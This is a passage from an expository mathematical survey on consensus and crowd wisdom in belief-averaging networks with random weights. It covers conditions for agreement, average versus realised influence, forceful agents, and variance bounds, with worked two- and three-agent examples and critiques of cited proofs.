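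The theorem also states that every agent keeps some influence. This requires every agent to have at least one listener in every round, even if only themselves. Mudekereza treats this requirement as a consequence of the other assumptions, but an example shows that it is a separate assumption. Suppose a coin toss in each round decides whether everyone weights all beliefs equally or everyone copies Ann. The first round's matrix has no zeros with probability one half, so the three assumptions hold. But if everyone copies Ann in the first round, she has all the influence and everyone else has none.

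A sequence of matrices may fail to produce agreement even if repeating any one of them would. Huang and colleagues show this with three agents and two patterns of listening. In odd rounds, Ann averages all three beliefs with equal weights, Ben copies Ann and Carol copies Ben. In even rounds, Carol takes the equal-weight average, Ann copies Ben and Ben copies Carol. Ann and Ben return to their starting beliefs every two rounds, so the group never agrees if those beliefs differ.

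| | Ann | Ben | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,140 | 1,260 | 1,200 |
| After round 1 | 1,200 | 1,140 | 1,260 |
| After round 2 | 1,140 | 1,260 | 1,200 |

In one round, Ben adopts Ann's belief and Carol adopts Ben's. In the next, Ann and Ben get their original beliefs back. Repeating either pattern on its own would lead to agreement. So would choosing between them by a coin toss in each round, because the same pattern would eventually come up many times in a row. Strict alternation and coin tossing both use each pattern half the time, so they give the same average weights, but only coin tossing produces a consensus.

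### When the average network is enough

The average network is the matrix of expected weights, E[X_t]. It is much easier to study than a random product because the theory of fixed weights applies to it directly. Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi and Ali Jadbabaie found that it determines whether the agents agree when rounds are independent and all agents give some weight to their own belief in every round. Under these conditions, the agents reach a consensus with probability one if and only if the second-largest eigenvalue of E[X_t] is less than one in absolute value. This means that at least one agent in the average network can influence everyone else, directly or through other agents.

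Self-weights matter because they carry information from one round to the next. Suppose Carol hears Ben today and Ann hears Carol next week. Part of Ben's belief reaches Ann because Carol has kept some of it. Links in different rounds therefore form paths. If the average network has paths from one agent to everyone else, there is a positive chance that all the necessary links occur in the right order within some stretch of rounds. Everyone then picks up a share of that agent's belief, and the gap shrinks. If there is no such agent, the average network has at least two closed circles. Any outside link that ever had a positive chance would show up in the average, so these circles are closed in every round and cannot be expected to agree.

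The result applies even when agents rarely hear from each other. Preciado, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2009), in *Variance Analysis of Randomized Consensus in Switching Directed Networks*, study agents who each hear every other agent with probability p in each round, independently, and give equal weight to their own belief and every belief they hear. With 100 agents and p = 0.001, about nine in ten agents hear nobody in a typical round, and the group has only about ten links, too few to connect everyone. The average network does connect everyone, so the agents agree with probability one, although the value they agree on is random.

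Preciado and colleagues restate the theorem without the condition on self-weights, although their own agents all satisfy it. Mudekereza gives an example that violates the condition. In each round, Ann and Ben both keep their beliefs with probability a and swap them otherwise. In the average network, each gives weight a to their own belief and 1 − a to the other's. The second eigenvalue of this network is 2a − 1, which is less than one in absolute value whenever a is strictly between 0 and 1. If Ann and Ben started at 1,140 and 1,260 and used these average weights in every round, they would converge to 1,200.

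In the random version, one of them always holds 1,140 and the other 1,260, but who holds which becomes unpredictable. With a = 0.9, the chance that Ann holds her own signal is about 55 percent after ten rounds and approaches one half. Her expected belief therefore approaches 1,200, as the average network predicts, although her actual belief is never 1,200.

The average self-weight is positive, but both self-weights are zero in a swap. If each agent gave their own belief even 1 percent weight then, every swap would shrink the gap between their beliefs by 2 percent, and both beliefs would converge to 1,200.

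A group can also agree in part. In another example from Mudekereza's paper, one kind of round has Ann and Ben both copy Carol while Carol averages their beliefs. In the other kind, Ann and Ben swap beliefs and Carol keeps hers. If Ann, Ben and Carol start at 1,140, 1,260 and 1,300, and Carol weights the other two equally, the first copying round leaves Ann and Ben at 1,300 and Carol at 1,200. From then on, Ann and Ben agree with each other but never with Carol. The disagreement lasts because the two sides trade beliefs in every copying round, just as the swapping pair does. Mudekereza attributes it to Carol's stubbornness, but Carol gives up her belief entirely in each of those rounds.

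### Two agents who choose their weights at random

For one family of random weights, Ann's influence π has a simple exact distribution. Suppose that in each round Ann and Ben each independently draw the weight they put on Ann's belief from a Beta(α, α) distribution, and give the rest of their weight to Ben's. This distribution is symmetric on the interval from 0 to 1. With α = 1 every weight is equally likely, while larger values concentrate the weights around one half and smaller values push them towards 0 and 1. Using a theorem that Chamayou and Letac proved in 1994, Mudekereza finds that π has a Beta(2α, 2α) distribution.

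If Ann puts weight U on herself in the first round and Ben puts weight V on her, the equation π = π'X_1 becomes

π_Ann = π'_Ann U + (1 − π'_Ann)V.

We can use the gamma distribution, a family of distributions for positive amounts, to see why Beta(2α, 2α) solves it. The sum of two independent gamma amounts is also gamma, and its shape parameter is the sum of theirs. If an independent Beta(α, α) draw splits a gamma amount of shape 2α in two, the parts are independent gamma amounts of shape α. If G and H are independent gamma amounts of shape 2α, then G/(G + H) has a Beta(2α, 2α) distribution.

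Suppose Ann and Ben have independent gamma amounts of shape 2α, and each divides theirs between the two of them in proportion to their first-round weights. The four resulting parts are independent and have shape α. Ann receives two of them, one from herself and one from Ben, so she again has an amount of shape 2α, and so does Ben. Ann's proportion of the total therefore has a Beta(2α, 2α) distribution both before and after the exchange. The exchange changes that proportion in the same way that the equation above changes π'_Ann into π_Ann, so this distribution solves the equation. It is the only solution, because enough rounds of averaging would turn any starting distribution into that of π.

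| α | Standard deviation of each weight | Standard deviation of Ann's influence | Chance that one agent has over 3/4 of the influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.08 | under 0.1% |

The average network is the same in every row, with all weights equal to one half. If Ann and Ben used those weights in every round, they would agree on 1,200 after a single round. With α = 1, they still agree on 1,200 on average, but the consensus has a standard deviation of 27 pounds even with the two signals fixed. Repeated averaging reduces the effect of the random weights but doesn't remove it, because the early draws affect the consensus so strongly. The gamma argument also works for larger groups if the parameters of the weights balance in a similar way, but whether such groups find the truth depends on how they spread influence among their members.

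### What the pattern of zeros settles

Weights are never negative, so positive contributions to a product of matrices cannot cancel. Where a product has zeros therefore depends only on where its factors have zeros. Mudekereza compares two groups whose first matrices are certain to have zeros in the same places. In each group, later matrices are drawn independently from the same distribution as the first. If it is possible for some product to have no zeros in one group, it is also possible in the other.

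Mudekereza proves this with the algebra of matrix semigroups, but there is a shorter argument. If the patterns match in the first round, each pattern has the same probability in both groups. Because the rounds are independent, every sequence of patterns also has the same probability in both groups, and the sequence determines whether a product has a zero. The same reasoning applies to products with one column free of zeros, so for independent rounds the patterns determine both whether the theorem's condition holds and whether the agents agree.

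A researcher can therefore replace complicated random weights with simple ones. Suppose Ben never listens and Ann keeps a random share of her belief. If we replace her random share with a fixed one half, she moves halfway to Ben's signal in every round and converges to it, so she must also converge to it with random weights. The sizes of the weights don't affect whether the agents agree, so a weight of one in a million works as well as one half. How often a pattern occurs doesn't matter either, as long as its probability is positive.

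Mudekereza suggests that the first matrix can help an observer predict whether a group will reach consensus. That works well if the pattern is the same in every round, but if it varies, an observer may learn little from one round. For example, if Ann and Ben both keep their own beliefs in the first round, they might be neighbours who average their beliefs whenever they meet, people who swap beliefs now and then, or strangers who never talk. Only the neighbours will agree. The rounds must also be independent, because the alternating group and the coin-tossing group above can have the same distribution of first-round patterns, but only the coin-tossing group agrees.

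In Proposition 7, the June 2025 version of the paper makes the stronger claim that if a group with independent rounds is wise and satisfies the consensus condition, any other such group with the same first-round pattern is wise too. If this is right, a planner could make a society wise by copying the pattern of one that already is.

Two groups with fixed weights show that the claim is false. Fixed weights count as independent draws, each with only one possible value. In the first group, all agents give weight 1/n to everyone. In the second, all agents give weight 1/2 to agent 1 and divide the other half equally among the remaining n − 1 agents. Neither matrix has any zeros, so the patterns are identical. Both groups agree after one round, but only the first is wise, because agent 1 has half the influence in the second however large the group is. With signals as scattered as the guesses in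 Galton's competition, the second group's typical error never falls below 31 pounds.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Since the two groups have the same pattern, all influence weights are positive in both. The proof then concludes that, because the largest influence weight vanishes in one group, it must vanish in the other. But a positive weight can be as large as one half. Copying a pattern can give a group a consensus, but its accuracy depends on the sizes of the weights. An index record updated in December 2025 lists the June version of Mudekereza's paper as the latest, so no correction had appeared there by then.

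### How long a group can stay divided

A group that is certain to agree eventually may still take a very long time. One measure of its speed is how quickly the chance of continued disagreement falls. Mudekereza adapts a result by Dragana Bajović and colleagues for groups in which rounds are independent, all agents give some weight to their own belief, and any two agents always give each other the same weight. The main danger in such a group is that it splits into two parts that do not communicate with each other.

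Let p_max be the largest probability, over all ways of dividing the group in two, that nobody listens across the divide in a given round. When the number of rounds t is large, the chance that the agents are still at least a given distance from equal influence falls roughly as p_max^t, so its exponential rate is |log p_max|. If no round can leave the group divided, p_max is zero and the rate is infinite.

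Mudekereza gives the example of two islands. Residents of the same island are always connected, and a single link between the islands appears with probability 0.1 in each round. Then p_max is 0.9, and the chance that the islands have had no contact after 50 rounds is about half a percent. Mudekereza proposes the measure as a cautious gauge of homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves, because it reflects how likely separate communities are to remain separate.

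In a second example, every agent has k possible ties, each independently active with probability p. Mudekereza gives p_max = (1 − p)^k, the chance that all of one agent's ties are inactive. This is correct for a circle, where k = 2 and cutting anyone off takes two inactive ties. It fails if fewer than k inactive ties can split the group. If two tightly knit communities share a single tie, for instance, the group is divided whenever that tie is inactive, so p_max is at least 1 − p however many ties each agent has.

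The measure also doesn't reflect how far people's beliefs move when they talk. Suppose Ann and Ben meet in half of all rounds, and each gives the other's belief a weight of 1 percent when they meet. Each meeting closes 2 percent of the remaining gap, so they need about 228 meetings, or roughly 456 rounds, to close 99 percent of it. Yet p_max is one half, which would suggest very quick agreement. The chance of a wide gap eventually falls by nearly half with each additional round, but only long after a typical pair has come close to agreement.

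### Speed and influence in a pair

For two agents, we can calculate how quickly the gap itself closes. Each round multiplies the difference between their beliefs by λ2, the matrix's second eigenvalue, which equals the weight Ann puts on herself minus the weight Ben puts on her. After t independent rounds, the remaining share of the gap is the product of t random factors |λ2|. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and by the law of large numbers the gap shrinks over time at the exponential rate

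E[−log |λ2|].

Mudekereza takes this formula from work by Walter Van Assche in 1986. If Ann and Ben both choose the weight on Ann uniformly, the distance x between their weights has density 2(1 − x), and the rate is

∫₀¹ −log(x) · 2(1 − x) dx = 1.5.

The gap then typically shrinks to e^(−1.5), or about 22 percent, of its size in each round, so three rounds close nearly 99 percent of it. When both agents draw their weights on Ann independently from the same distribution, agreement is slowest under the arcsine distribution, Beta(1/2, 1/2). Its rate is log 4, so the gap still typically shrinks to a quarter of its size in each round. Randomness does slow this pair down, since they would agree after one round if every weight were fixed at its average of one half.

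Mudekereza also argues informally that agreement comes faster when weights persist moderately from round to round than when they are fixed or drawn independently. In this variant, each new matrix mixes the previous round's matrix with a fresh random draw. Whether persistence helps depends on the possible draws. If the fresh draws are the "keep" and "swap" matrices, independent rounds never produce agreement, but mixing successive draws gives intermediate weights that do. If every fresh draw gives equal weight to everyone, independent rounds produce agreement at once and persistence can only delay it.

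Random weights can greatly speed up agreement among people who seldom change their minds. If Ann and Ben each give a fixed weight of 0.99 to their own belief, the second eigenvalue is 0.98, so the gap between their beliefs shrinks by 2 percent per round. Closing 99 percent of the gap takes about 228 rounds, since 0.98²²⁸ is about 0.01. They converge to the average of their signals.

Now suppose that in each round Ann and Ben independently keep their own belief with probability 0.99 and otherwise copy the other's. The average network is the same. They agree as soon as one copies while the other keeps, which happens with probability 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198 in each round. If both copy at once, they swap beliefs and the gap remains. They therefore agree after about 50 rounds on average, and half of such pairs agree within 35 rounds.

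The average gap across many pairs is almost the same with copying as with fixed weights, about 1 percent of its original size after 228 rounds. With fixed weights every pair has 1 percent of its gap left, whereas with copying about 99 percent of pairs agree exactly and the rest still have their full gap. Every matrix product in the copying case contains zeros, so Mudekereza's condition fails. The pair agrees anyway because a round in which only one agent copies the other produces a matrix with a column that has no zeros.

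Between these extremes, Mudekereza studies weights that vary by an adjustable amount around a fixed network. With the same average weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the gap at one intermediate setting typically shrinks by about 3.3 percent per round in the long run, compared with 2 percent for fixed weights. At that setting, Ann's influence is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. As the weights vary more, the pair behaves more like one in which each person either keeps their own opinion or copies the other's, and Ann's influence is more likely to be close to 0 or 1.

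The copying pair agrees either on Ann's signal or on Ben's, each with probability one half. If both signals have variance σ², the consensus also has variance σ², compared with σ²/2 for the pair with fixed weights. Ann and Ben each have an influence of one half on average, but in any one conversation one of them has all the influence.

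## Average influence, largest influence and the criterion for accuracy

With random weights, "the largest average influence" can mean either max_i E[π_i] or E[M]. To get the first, we average each agent's influence over many conversations and take the highest average. To get the second, we take the largest influence weight in each conversation, M, and average it over many conversations. A different agent can hold the largest weight each time.

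E[M] is never the smaller of the two, because in every conversation M is at least as large as any particular agent's weight. The two quantities can differ greatly even in a group of two agents.

| What happens in each round | max_i E[π_i] | E[M] |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben both give each belief weight 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A fair coin decides which of them moves halfway to the other | 0.50 | 0.75 |
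| Each keeps their own belief with probability 0.99 and otherwise copies the other | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Ann moves halfway to Ben with probability 0.8; otherwise Ben moves halfway to Ann | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The accuracy of a large group depends on E[M]. But max_i E[π_i] is much easier to calculate, and if it doesn't vanish, neither does E[M].

### Average influence and the average network

Adding a round at the start of a conversation gave the equation π = π'X_1, where π' is the influence vector from the second round on. If the rounds are independent, π' is independent of X_1, so the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations. Since π' has the same distribution as π,

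E[π] = E[π] E[X_1].

This is the equation s = sT with the average network in place of T, so an agent's average influence is their eigenvector centrality in that network. The solution is unique whenever the group is certain to agree, because the average network then has only one closed circle.

*On Asymptotic Consensus Value in Directed Random Networks* (Preciado, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie, 2010) credits the result to earlier work by Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie. We can also see it from the expected beliefs. With independent rounds, the expected beliefs after t rounds are E[X_1]ᵗ p(0), the same as the beliefs of a group that uses the average weights in every round.

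In the last row of the table, Ann gives Ben an average weight of 0.8 × ½ = 0.4, and Ben gives Ann 0.2 × ½ = 0.1. Ann's average influence satisfies s_Ann = 0.6 s_Ann + 0.1 s_Ben, so Ben has four times as much as she does, and their average influences are 0.2 for Ann and 0.8 for Ben. If Ann listens in the first round, Ben ends up with 0.9 of the influence on average. If Ben listens first, Ann ends up with 0.6 on average. Whoever the other listens to in the first round always ends up with at least half the influence, so E[M] is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84.

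Preciado and colleagues use the result to find what happens when some people listen more often than others. Agent i has d_i possible contacts, hears each of them with probability p_i in any round, and gives equal weight to their own belief and every belief they hear. If m_i is the average weight that agent i puts on their own belief, then

E[π_i] is proportional to d_i/(1 − m_i), where m_i = (1 − (1 − p_i)^(d_i+1)) / (p_i(d_i + 1)).

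The numerator is the degree formula for fixed mutual ties, and the denominator corrects for self-confidence. Suppose everyone has ten contacts. A person who hears each contact in one round out of twenty has an average self-weight of 0.78, compared with 0.18 for someone who hears each contact half the time. The first person has about 3.8 times as much average influence, only because they hear their contacts less often.

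The degree formula doesn't always hold when ties change. Mudekereza applies it to random networks of mutual ties and concludes that the group is wise if and only if the expected largest share of all ties goes to zero. The stated assumption is that degrees are stationary, but the formula requires each agent's degree to stay the same throughout a conversation, because only then does the same vector s satisfy s = sX_t in every round.

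The earlier group of 200, with a hub, 99 followers tied only to the hub and a tightly knit circle of 100, shows how much this matters. With fixed ties, the hub's influence was 1/101. If the other 199 people instead swap places at random before every round, the network keeps the same shape and the hub still has 1/101 of the degrees. In the average network, however, everyone else spends about half their time as a follower, giving the hub all their weight. The hub's average influence a then satisfies a ≈ ½(1 − a), so a is about one third. The hub gains because its followers in any round now have influence to pass on, whereas with fixed ties they had almost none.

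Preciado and colleagues suggest correcting for known average influences by dividing each agent's starting value by that agent's average influence. They leave out a further division by n, which is needed to make the expected consensus equal the plain average of the original values. But if influence is random, the correction can make the consensus much less accurate.

Ann and Ben have average influences of 0.2 and 0.8 and signals of 1,140 and 1,260 pounds. Their consensus averages 1,236 pounds, with a standard deviation of 28. After the correction, Ann starts from 2,850 and Ben from about 788. Their consensus now averages 1,200 pounds, but the standard deviation rises to 476 because the starting values are much further apart, so the same change in influence moves the consensus much more.

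### When rounds are correlated

If the rounds are correlated, average influence can differ from centrality in the average network. Suppose Ann and Ben alternate between two types of round, A and B, and a coin toss decides which comes first. In type A, both give weight 0.9 to Ann's belief and 0.1 to Ben's. In type B, Ann moves halfway to Ben's belief while Ben keeps his own.

Ann puts an average weight of 0.7 on herself, and Ben puts an average weight of 0.45 on Ann. Ann's centrality is therefore 0.6 and Ben's is 0.4. To find their actual influence, we only need the first two rounds, because a round of type A always produces agreement.

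| First round | Ann's influence | Ben's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Type B, followed by type A | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| Centrality in the average network | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With signals of 1,140 and 1,260, the average consensus is 1,179 pounds, while the average network predicts 1,188. The average consensus would be 1,188 if an independent coin toss chose the type of each round.

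The difference comes from rounds of type B, which halve the share of Ann's own signal in her belief. When the types alternate, a round of type A always follows, and Ann's current belief then gets 0.9 of the weight, half of which goes to her original signal. With independent rounds, another round of type B may come next and dilute her signal again. When the types alternate, π' in the equation π = π'X_1 therefore depends on X_1, so the expectation of their product is not the product of their expectations.

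Correlation can even produce unequal average influence when the average network is doubly stochastic. If Ann puts a weight of only 0.2 on her own belief in rounds of type B, she and Ben have equal centrality in the average network. But her influence is 0.9 if a type A round comes first and 0.18 if a type B round does, so it averages 0.54.

### Forceful agents

Average influence can also become unequal because some people influence others more than others influence them. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi (2009), in *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks*, study a society in which two people meet in each round. Usually both adopt the average of their beliefs. Sometimes they disagree and both keep their beliefs. But if one of them is forceful, the other may move most of the way to the forceful agent's belief, which stays the same. A forceful agent could be a political leader, a news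 outlet or a stubborn person.

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that even forceful agents occasionally take in information from others. Everyone then reaches a consensus, and because the rounds are independent, average influence equals centrality in the average network. Without forceful agents, every matrix is doubly stochastic, so everyone has influence 1/n in every conversation. The consensus is random when there are forceful agents, and the paper measures each agent's excess influence, E[π_i] − 1/n.

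In one of their examples, six people form two trios, with a single link between the trios. At first, the forceful agent is the person in the left trio who has that link. When the linked person in the right trio approaches the forceful agent, half of the time they adopt the agent's belief almost completely. On average, each person in the left trio then has 1.25/6 of the influence (about 21 percent), and each person in the right trio has 0.75/6 (12.5 percent). If everyone in the left trio starts at 1,260 pounds and everyone in the right trio at 1,140, the expected consensus is 1,215 pounds, while the average of the starting beliefs is 1,200.

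The forceful agent's two companions gain as much influence as the forceful agent does. They gain because they help shape the beliefs that the forceful agent passes on. Within a trio, any two people give each other the same average weight, so the influence equation balances if all three have equal influence. Only the link between the trios has unequal average weights. The person on the right gives 5/3 as much weight across it as they receive, so each member of the left trio must have 5/3 as much influence as each member of the right trio.

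When the forceful agent instead influences another member of the same trio, only those two agents' influence changes. The forceful agent has 1.18/6 of the influence, the influenced one has 0.82/6, and the other four have 1/6 each. Acemoglu and colleagues explain the difference with a random walk on the network without forcefulness. An agent gains influence if the walk reaches them sooner from the forceful agent than from the influenced one. The walk reaches each trio sooner from that trio's end of the link between them than from the other end. But it takes equally long on average to reach anyone else from either of two members of the same trio who have no outside links.

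If the two communities are equally large and the weights across the link stay in the ratio 5 to 3, the left one has 62.5 percent of the influence, whatever their size. Acemoglu and colleagues count this as misinformation because they define the truth as the plain average of the starting beliefs. The imbalance does much less harm when signals are independent and unbiased, because each member of the left community has an average influence of only 1.25/n, which vanishes as n grows, and the errors within each community cancel. The imbalance becomes a serious problem if the members of one community share a bias, since averaging within the community cannot remove it.

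Acemoglu and colleagues also give an upper bound on how unequal average influence can become:

√( Σ_i (E[π_i] − 1/n)² ) ≤ F/(1 − λ2).

F is the probability that a forceful agent influences someone in a given round. λ2 is the second eigenvalue of the average network that would result if forceful agents compromised like everyone else, and 1 − λ2 is larger in well-connected networks. They conclude that if 1 − λ2 stays above some positive constant, the effect of a fixed number of forceful agents, each influencing others at a fixed total rate, shrinks to zero as the society grows.

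In their model, however, 1 − λ2 can't do so. Only one pair meets per round, so the average network is close to one in which everyone keeps their own belief. The gaps between 1 and the network's other n − 1 eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so the smallest gap, 1 − λ2, is at most 1/(n − 1). F is also proportional to 1/n, so the bound, which is a ratio of the two, doesn't shrink as n grows.

The conclusion also needs forceful agents to keep listening as the society grows. Suppose that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. People who approach Ann move halfway to her belief, and she keeps hers. When she approaches someone, they both adopt the average with probability δ and otherwise change nothing. Balancing the influence she receives with the influence she passes on gives

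E[π_Ann] = (1 + 1/δ) × anyone else's average influence.

If δ = 1, Ann has only twice as much influence as anyone else, so her share of the total is negligible in a large society. If δ = 1/100, she has 101 times as much, or about 11 percent of the total in a group of 787. If δ falls as 1/n, her average influence approaches one half, even though she influences others no more often than before.

### The criterion

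Mudekereza's theorem on accuracy applies to groups that satisfy the conditions for consensus, whether or not their rounds are independent. The signals satisfy the same conditions as in the fixed-weight theorem and don't depend on the weights. A growing sequence of such groups is wise if and only if

E[M] → 0 as n → ∞.

Mudekereza describes this in words as the average influence of the most influential agent vanishing. The theorem would be false if that meant that max_i E[π_i] vanishes, though a reader could easily take it that way.

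We can prove the theorem by first treating the conversation as known. Given the influence weights, the consensus is an ordinary weighted average of independent signals. Its mean is μ and its variance is Σ π_i²σ_i². The law of total variance states that the overall variance of a quantity is the average of its conditional variance plus the variance of its conditional mean. Here the conditional mean is μ in every conversation, so the second part is zero and

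variance of the consensus = E[ Σ π_i²σ_i² ].

If every signal's variance lies between σ²_min and σ²_max, the variance of the consensus therefore lies between σ²_min E[H] and σ²_max E[H], where H = Σ π_i² is the concentration of influence. The inequalities M² ≤ H ≤ M from the fixed-weight case hold in every conversation. Taking expectations, and using the fact that the average of a square is at least the square of the average, we get

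σ²_min (E[M])² ≤ variance of the consensus ≤ σ²_max E[M].

If E[M] goes to zero, the right side does too, and Chebyshev's inequality shows that the consensus converges to the truth. If E[M] exceeds some c > 0 in infinitely many groups, the variance of the consensus in those groups is at least c²σ²_min. Because the signals lie within a fixed range, the variance can stay that large only if the probability of a substantial error doesn't fall to zero, by the same argument as with fixed weights.

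Mudekereza's proof of the second half skips a step. Mudekereza notes that the consensus is not constant in any group and concludes that its variance must stay above a single δ > 0 in all of them. But variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are all positive and still go to zero. The lower bound above supplies the missing step, so the theorem is correct under the stated assumptions about the signals.

The bounds also apply to a single group. If signals are as scattered as Galton's guesses and E[M] is 1 percent, the typical error of the consensus is between 0.6 and 6.2 pounds. The error is near the lower end if one agent always has 1 percent of the influence and the rest is spread very thinly among the others. It is near the upper end if a hundred agents have 1 percent each, or if a single agent has all the influence in one out of every hundred conversations.

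Since M is never greater than one, E[M] goes to zero exactly when, for every positive share, the chance that anyone has more than that share of the influence goes to zero. Someone may still dominate a conversation, provided the chance of this goes to zero as the group grows. Suppose a group reaches the plain average in nine conversations out of ten and adopts one member's signal in the tenth. Its E[M] is about 0.1, however large it is. The group isn't wise, because its chance of being far from the truth doesn't go to zero.

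### Equal average influence without accuracy

We can now say exactly what average influence leaves out. For any random quantity, the average of the square is the square of the average plus the variance. Applying this to each influence weight and adding up gives

E[H] = Σ_i (E[π_i])² + Σ_i var(π_i).

If the rounds are independent, the first sum depends only on centrality in the average network. The second sum measures how much influence varies from one conversation to the next. Wisdom requires both sums to vanish. The first vanishes exactly when the largest average influence, max_i E[π_i], does, for the same reason that H vanishes with the largest weight when weights are fixed. This condition is therefore necessary for wisdom but not sufficient, because the second sum must also vanish.

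We can also see this from the random walk that traces a belief back to its source. In a given conversation, the walk ends at agent i's signal with probability π_i. If we trace the consensus twice through the same conversation, we reach the same signal both times with probability H. If we instead trace it once through each of two independent conversations, the probability is Σ(E[π_i])², which is lower than H by the sum of the variances of the π_i.

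A simple example shows how large the difference can be. In each round, a randomly chosen one of the n agents is the leader. Everyone, including the leader, puts weight 0.9 on the leader's belief and spreads the remaining 0.1 equally over all n beliefs. All agents use the same weights, so they agree after the first round and their beliefs don't change after that. The first leader ends up with influence 0.9 + 0.1/n and everyone else with 0.1/n.

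Each agent has a 1/n chance of being the first leader, so all average influences are exactly 1/n. The average network gives equal weight to everyone, and a group that used those average weights in every round would reach the plain average immediately. But in the random group

E[H] = 0.81 + 0.19/n,

of which average influence accounts for just 1/n. The variances account for the remaining 0.81(1 − 1/n). With Galton's spread of guesses, the typical error is about 56 pounds, whether the group has a hundred members or a million.

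This group has only one conversation, and a single person's error makes up most of the result. Choosing the leader at random is fair to the members but doesn't make that result more accurate. If the group could repeat the conversation many times from the same signals, the average of the results would be very close to the truth, because each leader's error would count about equally often.

Frasca and Fagnani (2010), in *Broadcast gossip averaging algorithms*, found the same problem in a method designed for wireless sensors. In each round, one randomly chosen sensor broadcasts its current value, and every sensor within range moves its own value a fraction q of the way towards it. If all sensors are within range of each other, each sensor's average influence is 1/n, but the error doesn't vanish as the network grows. For q = ½, E[H] approaches one third.

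The error does vanish in large, regular networks where each sensor reaches only a few neighbours, such as rings and grids, and average influence is 1/n there too. These networks take longer to agree as they grow, while the fully connected network stays fast. Frasca and Fagnani found the same pattern when several sensors can broadcast at once and a sensor that receives two messages at once loses both.

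Since average influence isn't enough, we also need the averages of products such as π_iπ_j. Multiplying two entries of π = π'X_1 and taking expectations gives, for independent rounds,

E[π_iπ_j] = Σ_k Σ_l E[π_kπ_l] E[X_1(k, i) X_1(l, j)].

This is another influence equation, but its unknowns belong to pairs of agents, and a group of 787 has 619,369 ordered pairs. General formulas for the solution are rare, so researchers often look for bounds.

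Preciado and colleagues derived an upper bound on the variance of the consensus for agents who hear their contacts at random. For given starting beliefs and a given variability of the weights, the bound tends to be lower when the average network would reach agreement faster. They simulated 100 conversations among three leaders, who had 4, 8 and 16 followers, with starting beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The consensus had a standard deviation of 0.0298, which fell to 0.0286 when the leaders listened more often and to 0.0274 when the first and last leaders were also linked. These differences could easily be due to chance, because with only 100 conversations each figure has a sampling error of about 0.002. The average network alone cannot determine the variance. The group with a random leader has the same average network as a group with fixed equal weights, but for given starting beliefs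 only the first group's consensus varies.

In Mudekereza's summary, wisdom requires the weights to concentrate around their average as the group grows and the average network to behave much like a doubly stochastic matrix. The group with a random leader meets only the second condition. But concentration isn't always necessary. In each round of one of Mudekereza's examples, either everyone gives equal weight to all beliefs or everyone keeps their own. These weights never concentrate around their average, yet every agent has influence 1/n in every conversation, because both matrices are doubly stochastic.

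### Keeping the variation small

Mudekereza gives a sufficient condition for wisdom that separates average influence from its variation. A sequence of groups is wise if max_i E[π_i] → 0 and there are constants C and d > 1 such that

var(π_i) ≤ C/nᵈ for every agent i.

Mudekereza proves this by bounding the chance that any agent has more than a share ε of the influence. Once all average influences are below ε/2, an agent's influence can exceed ε only if it is at least ε/2 above its average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of this is at most 4C/(ε²nᵈ) for each agent. The chance that it happens to at least one of the n agents is at most n times this bound, or 4C/(ε²nᵈ⁻¹), which goes to zero as n grows because d is greater than one.

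The decomposition of E[H] gives a shorter proof. The first sum vanishes because max_i E[π_i] does, and the second is at most n · C/nᵈ. The decomposition also shows that the condition is stronger than necessary, since only the sum of the variances has to vanish. A single agent whose influence has variance 1/√n would violate the condition for large n, but wouldn't prevent wisdom if the other variances were small enough.

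However, we can't relax the condition to d = 1. With a random leader, each agent's influence has a variance of about 0.81/n, so the sum of the variances over all n agents stays at about 0.81 as n grows.

To use the condition, we still need to know how much influence varies. Frasca and Hendrickx (2011), in *On the mean square error of randomized averaging algorithms*, found a way to bound this without solving for the products E[π_iπ_j]. They assume that the rounds are independent and that the average network is doubly stochastic. Let γ be the largest total weight that agents can give to others in one round, divided by the smallest weight that anyone can give to their own belief. For a group that reaches consensus, their result implies that

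Σ_i var(π_i) ≤ γ/(n + γ).

The group's average belief can change only when some agents adopt part of a different belief. If agents always keep some of their own belief, such changes also tend to reduce disagreement, measured by the variance of beliefs. Frasca and Hendrickx show that in each round, the expected squared distance between the current average and the original one grows by at most γ/(n + γ) times the expected fall in disagreement. Disagreement can't fall below zero, so the expected squared distance is never more than γ/(n + γ) times the initial disagreement.

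Unlike earlier bounds for the broadcasting method, this argument doesn't depend on how fast the group agrees. Those bounds failed in large rings, where agreement is slow. One grew in proportion to the size of the ring, although the actual error shrinks. The new bound also applies to each agent separately, giving var(π_i) ≤ γ/n². If γ stays bounded as the group grows, Mudekereza's condition holds with d = 2.

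Suppose that in each round one randomly chosen person moves their belief halfway toward another person's. Then γ = 1, because the listener gives weight ½ to someone else and keeps at least ½ for their own belief. In a group of 787 with Galton's spread of guesses, the typical error is at most 3.1 pounds, compared with 2.2 for the plain average. If one person in a circle speaks and both neighbours move halfway toward the speaker's belief, γ = 2 and the typical error is at most 3.8 pounds. If everyone hears the speaker, γ = 786 and the bound is no longer useful, since the typical error is about 36 pounds.

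For a large group to become accurate, listeners must keep part of their own belief, even if only one person listens at a time. If listeners copy the speaker completely, beliefs never mix. They disappear one by one until everyone holds the same original signal, so E[H] is 1, although each agent's average influence is still 1/n. If listeners keep even 1 percent of their own belief, γ is 99, and the error vanishes as the group grows.

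Many people can also listen at once without harming accuracy, as long as they don't all hear the same person. Frasca and Hendrickx extend their result to groups in which people's updates are only weakly dependent on each other, such as the model in which everyone hears each of the others independently with the same probability. In *Variance Analysis of Randomized Consensus in Switching Directed Networks*, Preciado and colleagues calculated that the variance due to random communication falls in proportion to 1/n if the average number of people each person hears stays fixed. Nearly everyone may update in the same round, but they hear different people, so no single belief spreads to the whole group at once.

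## How concentrated influence is in particular random networks

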